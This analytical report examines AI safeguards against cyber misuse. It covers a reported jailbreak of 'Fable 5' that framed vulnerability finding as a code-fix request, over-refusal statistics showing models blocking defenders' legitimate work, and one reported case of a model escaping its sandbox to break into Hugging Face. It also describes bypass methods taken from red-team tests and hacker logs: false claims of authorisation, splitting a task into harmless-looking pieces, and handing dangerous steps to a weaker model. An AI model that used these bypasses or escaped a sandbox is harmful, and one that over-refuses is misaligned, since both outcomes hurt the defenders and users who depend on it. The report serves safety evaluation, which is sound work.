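The Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's security classifiers with an ordinary-looking request to fix code. Katie Moussouris, who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and runs the firm Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when asked. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps.

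A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) notes in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could therefore use the same process to look for weaknesses. Anthropic later reported that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

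The next day, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. When talks failed, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening. Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 too, although the bypass was of Fable 5's safeguards.

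### The dispute over what the bypass unlocked

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known. When the company later tested other models on the examples in the Amazon report, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and that the work it allowed was routine defence.

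The government's case comes mostly from unnamed officials. They maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Herrera and Nolan. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, publicly called the issue serious but said it "should be easily resolved".

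An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Kahn reports that Amazon's reasons for testing Fable 5's safeguards remained unclear. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

Moussouris sided with Anthropic. She argues that the behaviour was not a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test every day, and that any attempt to block it would weaken the model for defence. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they signed, so the letter is weak evidence about what the researchers found, though it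 is good evidence that defenders valued the model.

Anthropic's tests show that other models could reproduce the results in the report, but not whether Fable 5 would have produced more from the same request on harder code. Many models can find a simple, well-known flaw, so a test made of such flaws can't reveal a stronger model's lead. Measuring that lead would require giving Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the reworded request on difficult, unfamiliar programs and comparing the results. Anthropic's announcement of the model's return doesn't mention such a test. Based on its benchmark results, Fable 5's lead would probably be modest if the request produced only patches, and could be large if it also produced exploits.

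The government may have had reasons beyond the bypass. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, amid concern about which organisations had access to Mythos.

Outsiders can't settle the argument, because neither Amazon's report nor officials' test results appear to be public. The letter imposing the controls gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic.

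### The new classifier

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already fixed the problem (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The official said the NSA and CAISI judged the changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models.

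The main fix was a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers only that technique, not jailbreaks in general or attempts by someone who changes the wording after each refusal. The classifier may also catch variants, as Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier did, but Anthropic gave no figure for them.

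The company acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. The increase is unsurprising, because the bypass used a request that programmers make all the time, and a filter that blocks it will also block some harmless requests. Moussouris had predicted this two weeks earlier.

Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the earlier safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, in which CAISI found the first changes inadequate. CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. Its own report would show whether it did, but only Anthropic's summary is public.

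When the classifier blocks the reported technique, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. An attacker would therefore probably lose very little on the examples in the Amazon report. The fix can matter only on code that is too hard for Opus 4.8, and evidence about the bypass on such code is missing.

### Looser limits in August and September

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. The block also affected patients asking about lab results and students asking about cells. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten its definitions of harmful and harmless biology, asked experts for comments, and retrained the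 classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent.

Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but it does not report how often the old and new classifiers triggered on them, so the 85 percent figure measures the benefit to users but not any loss of protection.

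Anthropic loosened the security limits on September 1 with a new model, Fable 5.1. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The head of one software company told Axios that the company's users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

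Part of this reduction came from a change in the rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that any user may now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. Anthropic still blocks such searches in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers often have access to nothing else. The classifier also became less likely to interrupt plainly defensive work such as patching known flaws. A fall in interventions can reflect a more accurate classifier, a more permissive policy, or both, and the 60 percent figure doesn't separate them.

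Two months after Fable 5 returned with a classifier built to stop it from revealing flaws in source code, Anthropic allowed a more capable model to find such flaws for anyone who asked. This fits the company's earlier claim that revealing such flaws was low-risk. It also suggests that the June fix was worth little as a permanent barrier, though it may have given Anthropic time to work out a better rule and the government time to become comfortable with the model.

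### Testing the looser version

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 resisted the company's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. It also reports that it had found no jailbreak of critical severity, the top level on its draft scale, for either model. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July and found no universal jailbreak.

Trajectory Labs, a contractor, ran the most informative outside test. Over about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, it tried to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, the testers split the job into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, without telling the model what the pieces were for. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit by having a weaker model supply the dangerous parts.

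The policy allows each of those pieces on its own. Anthropic replies that the approach took a lot of manual work, suited only particular tasks, and depended on the second model for the critical steps. The company expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the failure adds little risk, but Anthropic reports no test of this.

### What the episode did to net risk

The evidence of reduced risk is strongest for the original safeguards as a whole. They kept an automated attacker from completing most tasks and sent flagged security work to a model that rarely builds exploits. They almost certainly reduced the risk from hackers compared with releasing the same model without them. The release probably still added some risk compared with keeping the model private, since AISI had already found ways to get at part of what the safeguards protected.

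The case for the June classifier is much weaker. It blocked one way to get help that was already available from other models, and it was acknowledged to hinder ordinary programmers, some of whom were presumably repairing flaws. It probably prevented little harm, and it could have increased net risk slightly if enough defensive work stalled. Checking this would require Anthropic to publish the share of ordinary coding requests flagged before and after the change, and the success rate of attackers who could adapt to the new classifier.

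The suspension is harder to judge. For more than two weeks, it closed every route to Fable 5, including AISI's, which looks more serious than Amazon's. But attackers could still use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, while organisations that protect important software lost their strongest tool. Nobody has published a count of the attacks the suspension prevented or the flaws that went unrepaired because of it.

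The accounts from Anthropic, Axios and Fortune describe no attack that used the Amazon technique, but this is weak reassurance because Fable 5 had been available for less than four days when it went offline. Anthropic could provide better evidence from its own records. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to study misuse, so it still had the launch-week records when it announced the model's return. It could have counted how many accounts had made similar requests, how many seemed to be looking for flaws in other people's software, and how many of those accounts gave up or tried new wording after July 1. It could also use the records to measure how often Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests just as well.

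## What blocked legitimate work costs

Safeguards block some legitimate work that protects other people, such as repairing a hospital's software. Most blocked requests matter less, but their value still counts towards net risk.

Frustrated users may also leave. Customers of one software company were considering doing so because of Fable 5's interventions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, their email and files may be easier to hijack. The first developer's figures would still improve, because its blocked requests would no longer include theirs.

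### Why rare attacks make strict filters expensive

Suppose people send a model 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A lenient filter catches 90 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of legitimate requests, about the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers refused. A strict filter catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of legitimate ones.

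| Filter | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | – |
| Lenient | 10 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Strict | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Harmless requests are so much more common than malicious ones that they make up nearly everything either filter blocks, even though both filters sound accurate. The lenient filter blocks about 56 harmless requests for each malicious one it catches. The strict filter catches nine more malicious requests than the lenient one but blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each additional malicious request caught.

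Whether that price is worth paying depends on how much harm a missed request does. If a wrongly blocked request costs the user two minutes, worth $1, the total daily cost is:

| Harm per miss | No filter | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5,000 | $5,500 | $50,050 |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | $15,000 | $51,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000,000 | $1,005,000 | $150,000 |

The strict filter is the best choice only if the average miss does more than $5,000 of harm. If the average miss does less than about $56 of harm, the developer would do better with no filter. Help with a slightly more convincing scam email might belong in the first row. Help with a pathogen could justify the strict filter even if only one miss in a million led to an attack, because an attack could do many billions of dollars of harm.

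Blocking protective work raises the threshold at which the strict filter is worth using. If one in every 1,000 wrongly blocked requests would have led to a repair that prevented $10,000 of damage, the average cost of a wrongful block rises from $1 to $11, and the threshold rises to $55,000 of harm per missed attack. If half of the blocked attackers get the same help from another model, each catch prevents half as much harm, so the original $5,000 threshold doubles to $10,000.

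The case for the strict filter is stronger when people can retry. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts gets past the lenient filter 65 percent of the time, but past the strict one only about 10 percent. An honest user who has to reword a question usually loses a few minutes.

The strict filter also blocks fewer legitimate requests for each extra malicious one it catches when attackers are more common. If 1,000 of the 10 million requests were malicious, it would block 500 legitimate requests for each extra malicious one caught, instead of 5,000. A developer might therefore use the strict filter only on accounts that have already set off several warnings.

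### How testers measure over-refusal

Early tests used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Röttger and colleagues' XSTest pairs such prompts with unsafe lookalikes, so a model can't do well by refusing everything or by answering everything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists 450 prompts and results for 81 models, and marks the test as saturated, which generally means that models score too well for it to tell them apart. Cui and colleagues' 2024 OR-Bench focused only on over-refusal.

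OR-Bench is one of five components of the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched on December 1, 2026. Four components are adapted from public tests, and the firm built the fifth to check whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests on the same kinds of subject that it answers, with more weight on the first.

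Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker would. This makes the comparison realistic for misuse, but a company that runs an open-weight model behind a filter could see quite different refusal rates.

The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out topics such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Starting with clear cases makes the scores easier to defend. But much of the dispute over blocked work concerns requests that have a legitimate use, and a good score is weaker evidence about those.

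An average of the two rates also can't show which filter does less total harm. In the example above, the strict filter refuses 99 percent of malicious requests, compared with 90 percent for the lenient one, but answers 99.5 percent of harmless requests, compared with 99.95 percent. A weighted average would rank the strict filter higher whenever refusals had more than about 5 percent of the weight. Yet at $1,000 per miss, the strict filter costs more than three times as much, because the model receives about 100,000 harmless requests for every malicious one, a ratio the average leaves out.

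Estimating what share of real requests a model refuses requires both its refusal rate on test prompts and how often real users send such prompts. Suppose a model refuses 20 percent of borderline requests and answers all others. If one request in 1,000 is borderline, the model refuses 0.02 percent of all requests. In a toxicology laboratory where half the requests are borderline, it refuses 10 percent.

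Test prompts are also simpler than real work. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that its prompts are artificial single messages and that it doesn't test sustained interactions. A refusal two hours into a long task can waste everything done so far, but most tests count it the same as refusing a single question. The XSTest results on Stanford's page come from models run without system instructions, though most commercial products use them.

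Developers could learn more about the legitimate work they block by having specialists review a random sample of blocked requests from their logs, though this would miss people who no longer send such requests because they expect to be refused.

### Defences that make answers worse without blocking them

Counting refusals also misses answers that a safeguard makes less useful. In *Gandalf the Red* (ICML 2025), Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues measured this effect with an online game run by their employer, the AI security company Lakera. Players try to talk a model into revealing a password, and each level has a different defence. For the study, the researchers randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three types of application, and shuffled the order of three of the defences. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in about five weeks.

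They treat attackers and legitimate users as separate populations, and score a defence by its value to the developer:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Q measures security, for example as the share of attackers who never succeed, however many times they try. R measures usefulness, for example as the share of legitimate sessions in which nothing gets blocked. The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much usefulness matters. The base-rate example suggests that this choice should depend on how many attackers and legitimate users there are and how much harm each successful attack or blocked session does.

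To measure R, the researchers sent the defended models 1,000 general prompts from a public collection and a second set of 60 legitimate prompts they had written to be likely to set off the defences. Most defences looked much less usable on the second set. A developer can therefore change how usable a filter looks by choosing different prompts, and Pfister and colleagues recommend using prompts from the application's real users.

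Two of the defences had no filter to block anything and only added instructions telling the model to protect the password. The longer set of instructions still made answers to legitimate requests substantially shorter and changed their content. The shorter set had a smaller effect in the same direction. Nobody rated the answers, and a shorter answer can be a better one, so this is only suggestive evidence that quality fell. It is stronger evidence that a developer who adds a paragraph of safety instructions and then counts only refusals could miss a drawback that affects every user. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions with fewer side effects.

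Pfister and colleagues also looked for security measures that hinder users less, such as limiting what the application does. With GPT-4, players beat an average of 1.73 levels against a general chatbot but 1.28 against one that only summarised text. A user who wants a summary loses little from this restriction.

Combining defences also helped, because they caught different attacks. When the researchers replayed the last prompt of each session against three defences, only 14.5 percent of those prompts were blocked by all three. For some values of λ, the best rule lay between blocking a prompt when any one defence flagged it and blocking it only when all three did.

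The researchers also tried ending a session after a set number of blocked prompts. With a limit of three, this stopped 75 percent of the attacks that had got past every defence. But the legitimate sessions it cut short would mainly be those of specialists. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05 percent of an ordinary user's prompts, the chance of three flags in a 20-prompt session is about one in 7 million. If it flags 5 percent of a chemist's prompts, the chance is about 7.5 percent. Pfister and colleagues built their test sessions by drawing legitimate prompts at random, which would hide some of this difference between users.

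### Whether security safeguards hinder defenders more than attackers

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders, using 2,390 prompts from a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts served legitimate defence, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help with system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attack), 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malicious software, and no requests to analyse logs.

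In Campbell and colleagues' March 2026 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent. These rates are a poor guide to current models because the tested models date from 2024 and because the study also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, identifying them by matching patterns in the text.

The pattern of refusals may have lasted longer. Prompts containing words such as "exploit" were refused 30.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.2 percent for other prompts. Some of this difference probably reflects what people asked for as well as how they worded it. When users said they had authorisation, the refusal rate was 21.8 percent, compared with 11.6 percent when they didn't. Campbell and colleagues then removed the statements of authorisation from those same requests, and the rate fell to 13.7 percent. Because the tasks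 stayed the same, this is better evidence that claiming authorisation made refusal more likely.

Refusals still affect some current models. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on November 25, 2026, has models attack 100 practice websites and services. Of 31 model configurations, it left 11 unranked because refusals stopped them in more than ten exercises. The other 20 had one refusal in total. The chart has a mark for models with verified cyber access, so ordinary customers might get more refusals. The exercises are closer to an attacker's work than to a defender's, although testers hired to probe a company's systems do similar work. BB Arena sells similar exercises for training models.

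A separate Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) comes closer to measuring the burden on defenders. Its tasks involve finding flaws in source code, reproducing some of them and repairing them, and none requires a working exploit. It counts tasks blocked by safeguards separately from tasks completed. Running it on the same model before and after a fix could show how much defensive ability the fix removed.

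In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) goes further and argues that these restrictions hinder defenders but not attackers. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for a test. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response. Bianco points out that most organisations lack the expertise to switch models in the middle of an attack, but doesn't say how long the delay was or whether it caused any damage.

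The best evidence about attackers comes from Bianco's colleagues at Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco. In August 2026, they analysed prompt logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Most of the hackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques. Often they just claimed to own the target or to be taking part in a contest, and some divided the work into harmless-looking pieces. One hacker abandoned a model that refused and moved to an uncensored one, which did the task. This is a rare direct observation of displacement, though in only one person.

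The safeguards had some effect. In several cases, models demanded proof of authorisation, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website. Another resisted helping someone build a tool to flood targets with traffic, but only after supplying a basic version.

Talos doesn't report how often refusals worked. Its sample probably makes safeguards look weaker than they are, since someone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to find. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings. Cisco Talos (2025) says its work includes building new detection methods for Cisco's products, and in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos's Nick Biasini said "Don't trust model guardrails" and advised building your own protections. Talos chose which cases to describe, though this doesn't make the logs themselves unreliable.

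Talos seems to disagree with Campbell and colleagues about whether claiming permission helps. They studied different models, though, and the students sent single messages, while many of the hackers argued with the model over long sessions. If both findings hold, a safeguard that responds to wording can block an honest user who explains the task once and still let through a liar who keeps insisting.

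Bianco's argument also assumes that attackers can easily switch models. Yet according to Axios, the hackers in the logs used mostly closed models, although open ones were available. They may have preferred closed models because they were more capable, or because their safeguards were so easy to bypass that there was no reason to switch. In either case, a stronger safeguard could make the hackers' work harder.

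How much harm comes from blocking legitimate work depends on how good the alternative models are. Bianco writes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. AISI found one of them four to seven months behind the best models at cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On the broader Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October, the top open-weight model scored 46 and the leading closed one 58. The gap was only 3 points on the previous version, but the firm had changed the tests since then. In BB Arena's exercises, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 of 100, one fewer than the leader, at less than a twentieth of the cost. But that ranking excludes models that refused too often, and those may include some of the most capable.

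A broad safeguard therefore mostly burdens defenders on routine work, but it can delay attackers by months on the hardest tasks. Bianco's claim is strongest where the blocked model isn't much better than other models, as seems true of the flaws described in the Amazon report on Fable 5.

### The case for broad blocking and for verified access

Campbell and colleagues want models to judge what a user intends instead of reacting to how dangerous a request sounds. The difficulty, as seen in Talos's logs, is that users can lie to a model that takes their explanations into account. Biasini acknowledged that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to serve people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

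Blocking the whole category avoids that problem, since an attacker gains nothing by inventing a better story. It also seems to make attacks more expensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests cost $24 on Grok 4.5, far less than on Claude Fable 5, which has a wide safety margin. The two models differ in other ways, so the margin may explain only part of the gap.

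Supporters could add that a developer can loosen an overly strict filter later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier, but can't take back an answer that has already helped someone cause a disaster. This argument is persuasive for biological weapons, where a single missed request could do enormous harm. It is weaker for common software flaws, which other models can also find.

Verified access can reduce the number of harmless requests that a strict filter blocks. Suppose 80 percent of the 50,000 harmless requests that the strict filter blocks each day come from professionals who can prove what they do. If the developer exempts them, the filter wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a day instead of 50,000. For each extra harmful request it catches compared with the lenient filter, it then blocks about 560 more harmless requests instead of 5,000 more.

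Exempting verified accounts also makes them worth stealing. Axios reports that some of the hackers Talos studied appeared to be using compromised company accounts. If one of the 100 daily malicious requests came through a stolen verified account, the strict filter would miss two requests a day instead of one, and the number of legitimate requests blocked per extra catch would rise to 625. The exemption would still be worthwhile in this example, but not if a single verified account could get enough help to cause a catastrophe. A developer might therefore exempt professionals from filters on finding software flaws but not from filters on pathogens.

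Users bear the burden of verification. If 20,000 professionals each spend an hour proving who they are, that is 20,000 hours. At two minutes per blocked request, the exemption saves them about 1,330 hours a day, so they recover that time in 15 days. Verification is less worthwhile for someone who needs help once a year, and some people may not want to tell an AI company who they are and which systems they are testing.

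Some people who do legitimate work also can't easily prove it. The students in Campbell and colleagues' contest had permission to defend their systems but no professional credentials, and an independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. These people would send many of the 10,000 requests that the filter still blocks. An organisation under attack can't wait several days for approval, so verification helps it only if it applied beforehand. Small organisations with no security staff are probably the least likely to have done so.

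## Comparing the failures that remain under different mitigations

A developer choosing between two fixes has to compare the attacks each one still lets through and the legitimate work each one blocks. Developers usually compare fixes by attack success rate, but two fixes with the same rate can leave very different risks.

### Two filters that each fail 5 percent of the time

Suppose an attacker needs a model's help with ten separate steps, and two alternative filters each miss 5 percent of harmful requests. A tester tries 20 techniques for disguising requests on every step, and about ten of the 200 attempts get past each filter. The successes against filter A are spread randomly across techniques and steps, while those against filter B all come from one technique that works on every step.

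If the attacker gets one try per step, the chance of getting past filter A ten times in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. Against filter B, one technique in 20 is universal, so an attacker who picks one technique and uses it throughout completes all ten steps 5 percent of the time.

The gap between filters A and B narrows when an attacker can retry. Suppose the attacker has a large pool of techniques, 5 percent of which are universal against filter B, and each try against filter A has an independent 5 percent chance of success.

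| Tries allowed per step | Chance of completing all ten steps, filter A | Chance of completing all ten steps, filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 64% |
| 50 | 45% | 92% |
| 100 | 94% | 99.4% |

An attacker who never gives up needs an average of 200 tries to get past filter A, 20 for each step. The average for filter B is 29, because the attacker needs 20 tries to find a universal technique and nine more to reuse it. Filter B is still worse, but by a factor of seven instead of 500 billion. Independent failures protect a model well only if something limits the number of tries. If the developer closes an account after ten failures, the attacker uses up about 19 accounts to get past filter A and about two to get past filter B.

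Filter B's weakness is also easier to share. Once someone posts the universal technique, the next attacker needs only ten tries, whereas a lucky success against filter A doesn't help anyone else. But filter B's developer has a single technique to block, which filter A's developer does not.

A single published rate doesn't show whether breaks occur independently on each attempt or depend on the technique used. Gray Swan reports a 1.4 percent chance of a break within one attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would produce at least one break about half the time, but if the result depended entirely on the technique, repeating the same one 50 times would work no better than trying it once. Testers can distinguish these cases by reporting how many steps the best single technique completes, alongside the average.

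### What typically remains under each mitigation

Mitigations also differ in how easily a developer would notice the remaining failures, and in how quickly it could repair them.

| Mitigation | Typical residual failure | Breadth | Effort to exploit | Chance of detection | Speed of repair | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Reworded request gets a full answer | Often broad | Minutes to hours | Low without separate monitoring | Days to weeks | Refusals on sensitive subjects |
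| Classifiers | Disguised or divided request gets through | Mostly narrow, sometimes universal | Minutes for weak ones, days for the best | High, because failed tries leave warnings | Hours to days | Blocked work in neighbouring fields |
| System instructions | Model follows a more persuasive instruction | Broad | Minutes | Low | Minutes | Shorter or altered answers |
| Safe completions | Answer contains too much detail | Broad but shallow | Little evidence | Low, because nothing gets blocked | Days to weeks | Less detail on dual-use questions |
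| Data removal | Model reconstructs or relearns the material | A whole domain | Low with other sources to hand, higher if it takes retraining | None on downloaded copies | The next training run | Weaker help for specialists |
| Structural limits on agents | Permitted action carries false or harmful content | Narrow | Depends on the rules | High if the system logs actions | Minutes for a rule, months for a design | Approval requests, some impossible tasks |
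| Verified access | Someone steals or misuses an account | Everything the account unlocks | The price of an account | Moderate | Minutes per account | Identity checks |
| Monitoring and bans | Harm happens before anyone notices | Broad | The price of new accounts | High for repeated attempts | Hours to days | Less privacy |

The rows describe tendencies, and the evidence for different rows comes from different models and attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which surveys such mitigations and their known limitations, describes the whole field as nascent.

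Which column matters most depends on the harm. For example, quick repair matters much more for long misuse projects than for prompt injections that do their damage in seconds. Developers can also use the table to choose combinations of mitigations. Adding a classifier to a model trained without dangerous material leaves some protection even when the classifier fails, because the model itself contains less dangerous information. Adding system instructions to safety training helps less, since the same persuasive wording may defeat both.

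### Plans that planted text can't change

Most of these defences leave a failure rate that testers have to estimate, but a structural defence can rule out some failures completely while leaving others open. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, does this for prompt injection (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*).

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and pay it. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program to search the mailbox, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and extracts those two values. Ordinary code runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may see it, and checks those labels against security rules before every action.

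Under CaMeL, a line planted in an invoice telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the model that chose the steps never reads the invoice. Rewording the line hundreds of times doesn't help the attacker. The guarantee assumes that the code is correct and that the user's request is trustworthy, so CaMeL offers no protection against jailbreaks.

The account number in the invoice could still be the attacker's, and the program will pay it unless a rule limits payments to known recipients or requires the user's approval. Somebody has to write these rules, which allow fraudulent payments if they are too loose and produce constant approval requests if they are too strict. Planted text can also make the second model return a false summary, which the user may believe. Some information can also leak through the program's visible behaviour. If it opens a web page once for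 every unread message, the page's owner can count the messages.

On the AgentDojo tests, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent without it.

### Making the remaining failures milder

A model trained to either answer fully or refuse may give a complete answer to a disguised request that looks innocent. OpenAI introduced a different method, safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules, and gives larger penalties for more serious unsafe content. If asked which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a model trained this way might explain what to keep apart and why, but leave out anything that would help someone produce a gas on purpose.

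*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., OpenAI, 2025) compared GPT-5 with the earlier model o3, and compared two experimental models, one trained with hard refusals and the other with safe completions. It found that safe completions made models more helpful, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

A model that fails more often can be preferable if each failure does less harm. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to 5 percent of dangerous requests, and each harmful answer does 100 units of harm. Another model reveals too much in response to 15 percent of them, but each of those answers does 10 units of harm. For every 100 dangerous requests, the first model does 500 units of harm and the second does 150, although the second fails three times as often. The advantage shrinks if an attacker can combine several partial answers, so testers should score what someone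 has learned by the end of a long session as well as each answer. OpenAI's results also depend on graders judging severity correctly, which is harder than judging whether a model refused.

### Removing what the model knows

Data removal is meant to limit what an attacker gets after every other safeguard has failed. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

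The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but erased only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the model would otherwise have had over its predecessor. The new model is still a far more capable hacking assistant than the old one, so the mitigation was partial even before anyone tried to undo it. Much of the remaining hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product.

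Nobody can simply switch off removal on an open-weight model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, as they can refusals and filters, but someone could still train the missing knowledge back in. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how a developer can test for this. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, using biological threat tasks with web browsing and, separately, hacking contests. That version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. If Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro and recorded the time and money it took, it would learn whether an attacker could recover those 9.5 points in an afternoon or would need a large budget.

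### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Comparing the remaining failures requires a common measure of how bad each one is. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026, it published a draft of a similar scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for hacking-related jailbreaks.

The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. This score is lower if an expert has to sort useful output from useless output. Breadth is the number of distinct targets or types of attack the technique works for, and a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a running attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain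 the technique. A published technique gets the top score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or public it is. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another open finding makes it much worse.

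Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turned off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4. An ordinary SQL injection demonstration, like those found in tutorials, would be CJS-0.

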